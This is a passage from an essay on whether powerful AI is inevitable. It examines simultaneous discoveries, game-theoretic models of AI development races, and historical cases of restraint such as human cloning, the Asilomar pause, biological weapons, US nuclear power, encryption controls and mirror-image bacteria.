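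This makes some discoveries more likely to be made and others less likely. Suppose that 100 of the thousand possible discoveries are obvious prizes with an average of 5.5 discoverers each, while the other 900 average only 0.5, so the overall average is still 1. People would then miss almost none of the prizes but about 546 of the others. A defender of inevitability can fairly reply that powerful AI is an obvious prize.

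Li and colleagues think their results support Merton's view that discoveries are inevitable, but their data don't establish this. They identified multiples by looking for papers that had each displaced the same earlier work in later citations, which does not prove that the papers made the same discovery. Their citation measure is also fragile. According to *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), a single missing citation can move a paper from one end of the measure's scale to the other. Like the older lists, their data contain no discoveries that people missed. Li and colleagues themselves say that funding, infrastructure and collaboration influence how and when breakthroughs happen.

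### Isolated societies

Barnett and colleagues' other evidence comes from societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found a civilisation that had developed separately from his own for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigation, cities with rectangular street grids, currency, monumental stone buildings and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

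They picked these similarities after the fact and did not count the differences. One of their examples is the concept of zero, but Europeans learned it from Indian mathematics through the Arab world rather than inventing it independently. The dates also vary enormously. Writing appeared in Mesoamerica more than two thousand years after it did in Mesopotamia, which is good evidence that societies tend to arrive at writing, but not on a fixed schedule.

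Drago's main counterexample is the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues list among the things that separate civilisations developed. Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport, although the Maya built long, straight, paved roads. Some historians explain this by the lack of animals to pull carts, but Drago replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows. Either way, someone there had thought of the wheel, so the case shows only that societies may decline to use something they have already invented.

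His better example is a geared machine for tracking the heavens, which craftsmen in ancient Greece built in the second century BC. Nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Like Sandberg, Drago thinks much of the order in which technologies are developed is not fixed, since people can build bigger shields without first building bigger arrows.

Drago calls the essay's position unfalsifiable, and Bostrom's conjecture has the same problem. But the claim that technologies arrive in roughly the same order is testable. The Greek machine is evidence against it only if historians can show that later inventions of similar difficulty came first.

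Modern science offers a cleaner test, because researchers can measure what happened when wars cut scientists off from each other. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when the share of citations going to enemy scientists fell by 85% and the titles of the two sides' papers became less alike each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis spent twenty years stuck on a problem, then learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such questions. But Soviet work does not seem to have transformed American mathematics when it arrived, perhaps because both sides already had the most important ideas.

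### One inventor or all of them

Simultaneous inventions are good evidence that an invention rarely depends on one person. Without Hall, Héroult would still have invented the same process for making aluminum. But as with the telephone, no government was trying to stop either man, and the patent system rewarded whoever was first.

One firm giving up a dangerous technology can have much less effect than every firm giving it up together. Suppose five firms each have an independent 50% chance of building a dangerous machine within ten years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 97%. If one firm gives up, that chance is still 94%. If all five stop and nobody else takes their place, it falls to zero. Even an agreement that only halves each firm's chance reduces the total to 76%.

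Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, makes a related objection to the essay. He accepts that humanity is not very good at acting together, but he thinks it is slowly becoming more capable of deliberate choice and could eventually choose its path through the tech tree. Heilbroner similarly thought that determinism applied to a period when institutions were weak. Kulveit does not show that better institutions will come in time, and he describes a race between people building them and people automating labour as fast as they can. But his objection explains why the record of inventors working without such coordination cannot settle what coordination could achieve.

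The record does show how hard a joint decision could be. In one of Potter's cases, seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another. An agreement to suppress it would have had to cover all seven and anyone else who might have tried the same alloys. Far fewer groups have the chips to train a frontier AI model, so an agreement on AI could work with fewer members as long as that remains true.

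## Competition and the claim that someone else will build it

A government may believe that all the developers of a technology could stop together and still think it would be foolish to stop alone. Its reasoning usually goes like this:

1. The technology gives whoever has it a large advantage.
2. Rivals will build it whatever we do.
3. If we abstain, we hand them the lead and the technology arrives anyway.
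4. So abstaining is pointless or worse.

The claim that someone else will build a technology requires only that one actor can't stop it alone, so it is easier to defend than the claim that nobody could stop it. Companies can make this argument too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes it as an obstacle to slowing AI, because each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

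The size of the advantage is open to dispute. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the winner of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work, might not gain enough of a lead to dominate everyone else. They also argue that racing would make catastrophes more likely, including nuclear ones. A smaller advantage weakens the argument from competition but does not defeat it, since firms also race for ordinary profits.

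### Competition as selection

In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that competition can make technology look like an independent force even though people choose it. On his account, a society that adopts a better weapon or a more productive machine becomes stronger or richer. Its neighbours then have to adopt the technology too, fall behind or risk conquest. After enough rounds, most of the surviving societies have the technology, including some whose people never wanted it. Dafoe called this military-economic adaptationism.

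Bertram's *International Competition in Historical Materialism* had described much the same mechanism, arguing that a higher level of technology makes a state more likely to survive but does not guarantee it. Suppose that in each generation, a society that refuses a technology has a 20% chance of losing its independence, and one that adopts it has a 5% chance. After one generation, 80% of the refusers are still independent. After ten, only 11% are, compared with 60% of the adopters.

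This helps reconcile determinists with their critics. Dafoe thought both could be right, depending mainly on the scale of the analysis. A historian studying twenty years in one country will find people making real choices, but comparing continents over a thousand years will mostly reveal the technologies of the societies that won out.

The mechanism works only for technologies that help the societies that adopt them. Competition gives nobody a reason to adopt a machine that destroys its owner along with the owner's rivals, although someone may still build one by mistake. The mechanism is also slow, so a society that refuses a technology will probably survive the first generation. A government deciding what to do about AI in the next ten years is in that position. Its position would be worse if AI gave its rivals an overwhelming advantage within a few years, and the disagreement about the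 size of the prize is largely about whether that could happen.

### How racing affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how competition affects safety, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

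A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. A team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. Teams keep cutting precautions until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

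s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when µ is 1, which means that the largest possible difference in capability counts for as much as abandoning all precautions.

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
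|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In this model, more hostility between teams always makes disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues with the related finding that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed.

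Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability. When they know everyone's capability, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. At maximum enmity, a leader 0.2 ahead of the second team chooses a safety level of 0.2, so its AI causes a disaster 80% of the time. The leader would have been more careful if it had not known the second team was so close.

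Every team in the model races, so the model cannot show whether a team should drop out. Each team also chooses its precautions once and cannot respond to what the others do.

### When going slow pays

A smaller example can show when a developer does better by holding back. Two developers are working on a powerful AI system. If both race, each wins half the time and the chance of catastrophe is 30%. If only one races, it always wins and the chance of catastrophe is 15%. As in the larger model, each developer values its own safe success at 1 and a catastrophe at 0. It values its rival's safe success at *v*.

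If the rival is racing, a developer that also races can expect 0.7 × (0.5 + 0.5*v*), and one that goes slow can expect 0.85*v*. Going slow is better when

0.85v > 0.35 + 0.35v

which means *v* must be more than 0.7. In the terms Armstrong and colleagues use, enmity must be below 0.3. The developer gives up any chance of winning, but in return it halves the risk of catastrophe.

The answer depends heavily on the numbers. In the next table, each row changes one of them and leaves the others as they were.

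| Change | Going slow pays if v is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Risk if both race is 50% | 0.42 |
| Risk if both race is 20% | 0.89 |
| Risk if both race is 15% | 1.00 |
| Risk if only the rival races is 5% | 0.58 |
| Risk if only the rival races is 25% | 0.88 |
| Own chance of winning if both race is 25% | 0.54 |
| Own chance of winning if both race is 80% | 0.79 |
| Catastrophe is worth −1 instead of 0 | 0.40 |

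A developer that is likely to lose has less reason to race, because racing would add danger for only a small chance of winning. If a second racer adds no danger, as in the row where the risk stays at 15%, racing is the better choice unless the developer would be at least as happy for its rival to win.

The example so far assumes that the rival races whatever the first developer does. Suppose instead that the rival may also go slow, and that if both do, each still wins half the time and there is no catastrophe. With *v* at 0.6, the first developer can expect the following.

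| | Rival races | Rival goes slow |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Go slow | 0.51 | 0.80 |

Each of two developers does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both went slowly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither developer can prevent the dangerous race alone, but they could prevent it together.

### Katja Grace's objection

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) doubts that AI is this kind of race. She starts with an ordinary arms race between two players. A player loses 1 unit by building weapons, but takes 10 units from the other player if it has more weapons. Each player is better off building weapons, regardless of what the other does.

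Grace then changes the game so that if anyone builds, both players lose everything, a loss of 10 units each. Neither player should then build, even if the other does, because the winner gains nothing. She argues that if AI is almost certain to escape everyone's control, a rival's project is no reason to start one's own.

Few people are that pessimistic, so she also considers a 50% chance of destruction, with the usual arms race if the players survive. The expected value is now −1 for building alone, −10 for not building while the other player builds, and −6 for each player if both build. Each player's best choice is therefore to do whatever the other does, so both can safely abstain if each trusts the other to abstain.

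Grace says she made up these numbers, but her game can show roughly when players should build. If the other numbers stay the same, players should always build when the chance of destruction is below 45%, never build when it is above 90%, and copy each other in between. If destruction were a loss of 30 units, three times as bad as losing to a rival, a player whose rival abstains should build only when the chance of destruction is below 22.5%. The 90% boundary would not move, because a player whose rival is building faces the same chance of destruction whether or not it builds too, so the severity of destruction doesn't affect its choice.

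This is the basis of the most serious reply to Grace. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the danger of a catastrophe, however large, does not affect players' decisions about whether to race, because the winner and loser would both suffer it. This reasoning is valid if a player cannot affect the danger by holding back. It fails if a second racer makes a catastrophe more likely, as in the worked example, or if holding back persuades the rival to do the same.

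Grace also imagines a friend who replies that, with the future at stake, we should race if there is any hope of surviving and our side would use AI even slightly better than theirs. She tests this argument with a spreadsheet model. In the model, AI that nobody has made safe has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future, and the rival is a little more likely than we are to misuse its success. The rival is racing, and if we put all our effort into safety, we have no chance of finishing first. Even so, putting all our effort into safety comes out best in the model, because half of the benefit of our safety work also reaches the rival. The result depends on this assumption, since if the rival ignored our safety work, we would give up our chance of winning and get nothing for it.

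Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar conclusion with a more detailed game. Two states are developing superintelligence, AI that is much better than people at practically all economically useful work. Each either races, accepting a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system safe. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, one version of their formulas gives these results:

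- If losing control would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race.
- Above 8.9 times, each state pauses even if the other is racing.

If the loser would still get 30% of the value of winning, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A state that is behind may also race while the leader pauses, because it sees a chance to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) likewise reports that falling behind leads to less safe development.

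However, a state that "pauses" in this model still has about an 18% chance of finishing first when an equally capable rival races, so pausing here is closer to careful development than to giving up. Two of the paper's seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues say competition still dominates world politics, though they think concern about losing control is growing.

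The chance of destruction in these games is each player's own estimate, and players can disagree. Suppose five developers would each build in Grace's original game only if they thought the chance was below 45%. If four of them estimate 60% and the fifth estimates 30%, the fifth builds. Better evidence about the danger could therefore do as much as a treaty to prevent a race. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even people who are trying to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe, and that officials might tolerate a 10% or greater chance of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival.

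### Rivals that can respond

People who claim that rivals will build the technology whatever we do assume that those rivals will not react to us. Fudenberg and Koh drop this assumption in a model where two firms develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Each firm can change its speed at any time, from stopping completely to going as fast as possible. A disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

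Suppose two firms' profits grow by 10% a year if both race, and safety research moves half as fast as a racing firm. If both firms go no faster than safety research, their profits grow by only 5% a year, but they face no danger. Racing is then worse for both if the risk of disaster is equivalent to losing more than 5 percentage points of growth a year. Restraint will last only if each firm also prefers it to racing while the other holds back.

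Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms always race when the danger is low, and that only restraint is stable when it is high. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety research and greater patience both make restraint easier to sustain. The firms in the model care only about profit, so they could show restraint without any concern for the public. Companies that also cared about harm to other people would find restraint easier.

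In the newer model, secrecy makes cheating more attractive, because a firm that hides its progress until it releases a product can build up a large lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite effect because the teams in their older model choose only once. Knowing that a rival is close leads those teams to cut precautions, and they can't punish or reward each other later. AI companies release new systems repeatedly and watch each other closely, so the newer model describes their ordinary competition better. The older one may fit a final race that ends with one decisive system.

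A developer also has little reason to hold back if it believes its rivals would race towards disaster regardless. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when firms doubt whether their rivals are rational, every equilibrium of its model may end in ruin.

### What one person or firm changes

Individuals often make the same argument about themselves: "If I don't do it, someone else will." This is usually partly true. Among the five firms that each had a 50% chance of building a dangerous machine within ten years, one firm's withdrawal hardly reduced the chance that somebody would succeed. But if each firm's chance of success stays constant over time, the withdrawal raises the average wait for the first machine from 2.9 years to 3.6, a delay of almost nine months. The delay is shorter if the firm's engineers and investors move to the other four.

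Dropping out can also change how carefully the winner works. Suppose the firm that leaves would have had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it finished first, while each of the others has a 30% chance. With all five in the race, the overall risk is 26%. Without the careful firm, it is 30%. Leaving therefore lowers the overall risk only if the others reduce their own by more than four percentage points. They might use the extra nine months to do this, and they might also become more careful because they have one fewer competitor, as teams usually do in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

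An engineer who turns down a job at one of these firms normally changes much less. The firm hires the next candidate, so it loses a few weeks and the difference in skill between the two. Refusing matters more if the engineer is exceptionally good or if many others also refuse. Grace points out that disapproval can spread, so that people who are not worried themselves start to avoid the work.

Whether being replaceable excuses someone is a separate question. Imagine that an engineer sells the design of the chemical machine to a terrorist who could easily have bought it from a colleague. The sale doesn't change the outcome, but few people would think this excuses the engineer. Similarly, another company's willingness to build dangerous AI is no excuse if building it wrongs people by exposing them to a risk they never accepted. But if the only objection is the resulting harm, the amount one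 developer adds matters a great deal.

Each of the five firms can truthfully say that someone else would probably have built a machine anyway. If that excused every firm, nobody would be responsible for a machine that they jointly made inevitable.

A company cannot consistently say both that its participation changes nothing, because someone else would build AI anyway, and that its participation makes AI safer. It can reasonably say that it has little effect on when AI arrives but a large effect on how safe it is. It then has to show that its standards are higher than its rivals' and that it isn't making them hurry.

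Besides building or quitting, a developer can offer to stop if the others do, and it loses little if they refuse. Grace gives the example of an America that would slow AI down if it could trust China not to race ahead. China could then get a joint slowdown by proposing one. In the prisoner's dilemma above, such an agreement would raise each developer's expected value from 0.56 to 0.80. But each could get 0.85 by breaking the agreement while the other kept it, so both would want a way to check that the other was complying.

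## Technologies that were delayed, banned or abandoned

Governments, companies and scientists have held back many technologies that looked useful. Some of these efforts have lasted for decades, and others failed within a few years. These cases matter because the claim that technology is unstoppable would be strong if people never gave up anything useful.

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, surveys technologies that were delayed, banned or abandoned. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet. Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built. In a later comment, Maas says his full list has about 160 candidates, many of which still need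 checking.

Some of the delays he describes were not deliberate. People had been weaving for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. These cases are evidence that technologies don't arrive on a fixed schedule, and the sawmill case suggests that even an imaginary ban can delay one. Restraint means deciding not to develop or deploy something that looks feasible and useful, so these cases are not examples of it.

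Maas reports that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had undertaken or considered. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 states that at least explored nuclear weapons, 17 that launched a programme and 10 that acquired deliverable weapons. Another summary by Bleek puts the number of programmes at 16. Of the 21 states that did not acquire deliverable weapons, 14 had only explored the idea. The other 7 were a large minority of the 17 that launched a programme. Not every state stopped willingly. Allied armies ended Germany's programme in 1945, and inspectors dismantled Iraq's after the 1991 Gulf War.

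This restraint did not stop the bomb from existing either, but it limited how many governments control one. It is therefore better evidence that states can contain a dangerous technology than that they can prevent it.

The research group AI Impacts uses a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms to others. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger has studied three: nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

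AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (2023) estimates that spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could stop global warming for $1–10 billion a year, with benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Large countries don't do it because nobody has done enough research to know that the risks are small, and that is because most climate scientists and some environmental groups oppose it. The taboo has depended on very few people. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) reports that the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years after one eminent climate scientist, Paul Crutzen, wrote about it in 2006.

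Challenge trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but researchers ran the first one only after regulators had approved several vaccines. Korzekwa thinks one reason for such caution is that regulators take the blame when they approve something that goes wrong and get little credit when it goes well. He says the main weakness of all three studies is that it is unclear how much of the enormous benefit to society any company or government could have kept for itself. Pfizer would not have earned trillions by saving a month, whereas AI companies can expect to keep much more of the value they create.

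### The argument from substitutes

Barnett and colleagues accept that people have held back nuclear power and human cloning, but they think we can learn little about AI from these cases. They argue that a technology is easy to give up when an alternative works about as well for nearly the same price, or when its advantages would take generations to arrive. But attempts to prevent a technology will fail, they say, when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. They cite the Catholic monarchies that censored the printing press without stopping Protestantism, and Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, which smugglers defeated by carrying the designs abroad.

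This is plausible but easy to apply in hindsight, because almost every abandoned technology has some substitute, and anyone can then say that its advantages were not overwhelming. A fairer test is to ask what alternatives people had at the time, and whether others with the same alternatives chose differently.

### Human reproductive cloning

In February 1997, scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult's udder cell. They had moved the cell's nucleus into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. Dolly was the only lamb they got from 277 such eggs.

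Governments restricted human cloning before anyone had a realistic chance of doing it. President Clinton barred federal funding for it within weeks of the 1997 announcement of Dolly, the cloned sheep. The Council of Europe opened a treaty against human cloning for signature in 1998, and dozens of countries passed their own bans. The UN General Assembly adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, because states disagreed about whether to forbid cloning embryos for research too. The United States still has no federal law against cloning a baby.

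No international inspectors check for human cloning. Enforcement depends on clinic licensing, criminal law in some countries, and the near certainty that a doctor who tried it would lose their career. In 2002 Clonaid, a company with ties to a UFO religion, claimed to have produced a cloned girl but never provided evidence. Nearly thirty years after Dolly the sheep, nobody has confirmed a cloned human, although Chinese scientists have cloned monkeys with the same basic method.

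Human cloning fits the argument from substitutes well. It would give some infertile people a genetically related child, but donated eggs and sperm already let most of them become parents. It would also lead to many miscarriages and probably some very sick babies. As Barnett and colleagues point out, a country that cloned its most talented citizens would wait decades for any competitive advantage, and by then it would have tested the policy on only one generation.

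Not everyone follows a norm of this kind. Grace notes that a scientist in China went to prison for editing the genes of human babies. The authorities punished him only after the babies had been born.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

Gene splicing had much greater potential benefits than cloning. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and insert it into another. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after a colleague warned that the bacteria might escape and infect people.

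In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

Nobody had the power to enforce this request, but there were no known violations. The field was small, its members knew one another, and a scientist who broke the pause would have gained nothing without publishing the result.

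The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, around 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with rules that matched the precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier work required sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them, and some experiments remained off limits. ORF Middle East credits these guidelines with influencing the rules of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide. The NIH's 1976 rules bound only researchers it funded, though companies generally followed them. The agency began relaxing them within a few years, after the feared accidents did not happen.

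Restraint therefore delayed some experiments by months and others by a few years, but bacteria were still producing human insulin by 1978. No other technique could do what gene splicing did, and the rewards for being first were large, yet competing scientists waited. This is more restraint than one would expect from the argument from substitutes. However, the scientists always meant to resume, and Barnett and colleagues allow that delay is possible. Asilomar is a good precedent for a short pause to write safety rules, but not for a permanent ban.

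### Biological weapons

In November 1969, President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, which had run since the Second World War, and kept only defensive research. Officials considered the weapons slow and unpredictable, and a country with nuclear weapons had little need of them. The United States also had an interest in discouraging a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy. It destroyed its stocks. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, banned states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons.

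The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members, which include Russia and the United States, can veto an investigation.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its own programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Korzekwa calls the programme the best example of a government secretly doing what most people consider unethical.

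The American decision fits the argument from substitutes, because nuclear weapons were an excellent substitute for biological ones. But the Soviet Union also had thousands of nuclear weapons, and it built biological weapons anyway, reportedly in part because officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The United States has kept to its decision for almost 57 years. The Soviet Union never complied, and for well over a decade no one outside the country could prove the violations.

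### Nuclear power in the United States

The United States curbed nuclear power without banning it. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (2023) traces this restraint to local protests, which stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California in the early 1960s and grew into national organisations. These groups never defeated nuclear power in national politics, even after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. The country has completed only two reactors begun after 1978, both in Georgia.

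Enforcement was easy, since nobody can build a nuclear power station in secret. The price was high. Americans use about 4,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, and AI Impacts imagines moving 20% of that, or 800 TWh, from coal to nuclear plants built under better rules:

- At a saving of $20 per megawatt-hour, electricity would cost $16 billion a year less.
- Coal causes about 25 deaths per TWh, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power about 0.03, so the change would prevent about 20,000 deaths a year.

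If nuclear power replaced natural gas instead, the direct saving would be close to zero and it would prevent about 2,000 deaths. That comparison has become more relevant because coal's share of American electricity fell from 45% to 20% between 2010 and 2022. The estimate also assumes that American builders could get much closer to South Korea's costs, which are about a quarter of American costs.

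Regulation was probably not the only cause. Demand for electricity grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates made projects that took a decade to finish especially expensive. Heninger is unsure whether activists set out to make reactors unaffordable or whether regulators had no reason to keep them cheap. But politics clearly mattered. France responded to the same oil crisis by building reactors until they supplied about 70% of its electricity, while Italian voters rejected nuclear power in 1987 and again in 2011.

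Coal and gas could replace nuclear power, as Barnett and colleagues argue, but they were cheap only because electricity companies did not have to pay for the deaths they caused. Slowing construction also slowed improvements in the technology. Korzekwa explains that reactors were getting cheaper with experience until about 1970, but then companies built too few to keep learning.

The restraint on nuclear power is now weakening. In *Small Modular Nuclear Reactors are a Dead End*, Heinberg (2026) concedes that far more Americans approve of nuclear power than a decade or two ago, and that Bill Gates and Amazon are investing in small reactors. In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue that the government is undermining nuclear regulation to serve the AI industry.

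### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For decades, the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. In the 1990s, officials generally let companies sell mass-market software abroad only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. There are 2⁴⁰ possible 40-bit keys, or about 1.1 trillion, and a computer that tries a million a second would try them all in 13 days. With 128-bit keys, it would need about 10²⁵ years.

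In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program with strong encryption, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years but did not charge him. By the time they closed the case, he had published the program's source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover printed books.

The Clinton administration promoted the Clipper Chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls, with government agencies holding spare keys to the encryption. Companies and civil-liberties groups objected, a researcher found a way to use the chip without letting the agencies decrypt the calls, and hardly anyone bought it.

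Barnett and colleagues say that these efforts collapsed within five years. That is right for the Clipper Chip, which the government announced in 1993 and had effectively abandoned by 1996, but the export controls survived in weaker forms until January 2000. For much of the 1990s, foreign users of American web browsers got weaker encryption, and American companies lost sales to competitors abroad. The controls delayed the spread of strong encryption but could not prevent it.

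Encryption had no real substitute, and online shopping made it valuable immediately, so the outcome fits the argument from substitutes. But encryption software was also extremely easy to copy, which would explain the outcome equally well. Nuclear weapons help to separate the two explanations, because they also offer a unique and overwhelming advantage, but the material for them is very hard to make. Two-thirds of the states that Bleek counts as having considered them did not acquire them. American protection was a substitute for some, such as South Korea, but it is a less convincing explanation for Sweden and Switzerland, which gave up their programmes despite belonging to no alliance.

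AI resembles both, since published weights spread as easily as PGP did, but advanced chips are much more like enriched uranium.

### Mirror-image bacteria

A current case is "mirror life", which nobody has built. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things use almost exclusively one of the two, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars. Chemists can make the opposite forms, and a mirror bacterium would be made entirely of them.

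On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists called for a halt to any attempt to create a mirror bacterium and published a 299-page technical report, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains their reasoning. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not react properly to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not affect it. It could therefore cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Much of this is extrapolation, and nobody can confirm it without building the organism.

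Some of the signatories had worked towards mirror life before they changed their minds. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that they do not believe anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria. In 2024 they thought the ability to do so was at least a decade away.

On 28 July 2026, the US government banned federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes biological agents more harmful (NIH, *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) includes the creation of mirror organisms in that category. CITI Program cautions that the policy is not a general ban on privately funded work. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium, but as of October 2026 no binding international prohibition exists. The Carnegie Endowment (2025)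 proposes voluntary commitments by scientists and funders first, then stronger government action.

Scientists disagree mainly about where research toward mirror bacteria should stop. Mirror molecules are useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly, and more than 20 approved drugs contain at least one right-handed amino acid. A ban that applied from too early a stage of research would block such drugs, but if it applied too late, researchers would already be close to making a mirror bacterium.

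The blog post *Nuclear Before Trinity* (2026) compares the campaign against mirror life with Asilomar. The important difference it finds is that gene splicing had transformative benefits, while a mirror organism would have marginal ones. That makes mirror life a fairly easy case for restraint, so success there would be only weak evidence that people could give up something as profitable as AI.

### What the record leaves out

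Nobody knows how often people give up useful technologies, because two errors distort the count in opposite directions. The first, which Maas emphasises, is that historians probably miss many cases of restraint, since histories of warfare cover the weapons that states built and give at most a footnote to those that nobody built. Restraint is also easy to miss in AI, because outsiders can see little of how organisations decide whether to build a system, as Chappidi and Singh (2026) point out in *To Build or Not to Build?*

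The other error is to assume that people chose to give up a technology when it had failed. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but the electric cars' batteries were also much worse than a tank of petrol. Cost, as well as fear of accidents, helped to end work on nuclear-powered aircraft. Maas fairly warns against assuming that every abandoned project was hopeless, but we can't be sure which ones would have worked.

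A made-up example shows how much lost records and miscounted failures can distort estimates of restraint. Suppose inventors seriously considered 200 technologies, built 100 and dropped the other 100. Of those dropped, 60 would never have worked and 40 were real cases of restraint. People therefore gave up 40 of the 140 workable technologies, or 29%. Now suppose records survive for only a quarter of the dropped projects, covering 15 that would have failed and 10 that would have worked. A historian who sorts these correctly will put the rate of restraint at 10 in 110, or 9%. One who counts all 25 as restraint will get 25 in 125, or 20%, which is closer to the true rate only because the two errors partly cancel out.

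Lists of cases can show that people sometimes give up useful technologies, but they can't show how likely restraint is to succeed. Looking at what the successful cases had in common is more informative.

### Conditions that helped restraint

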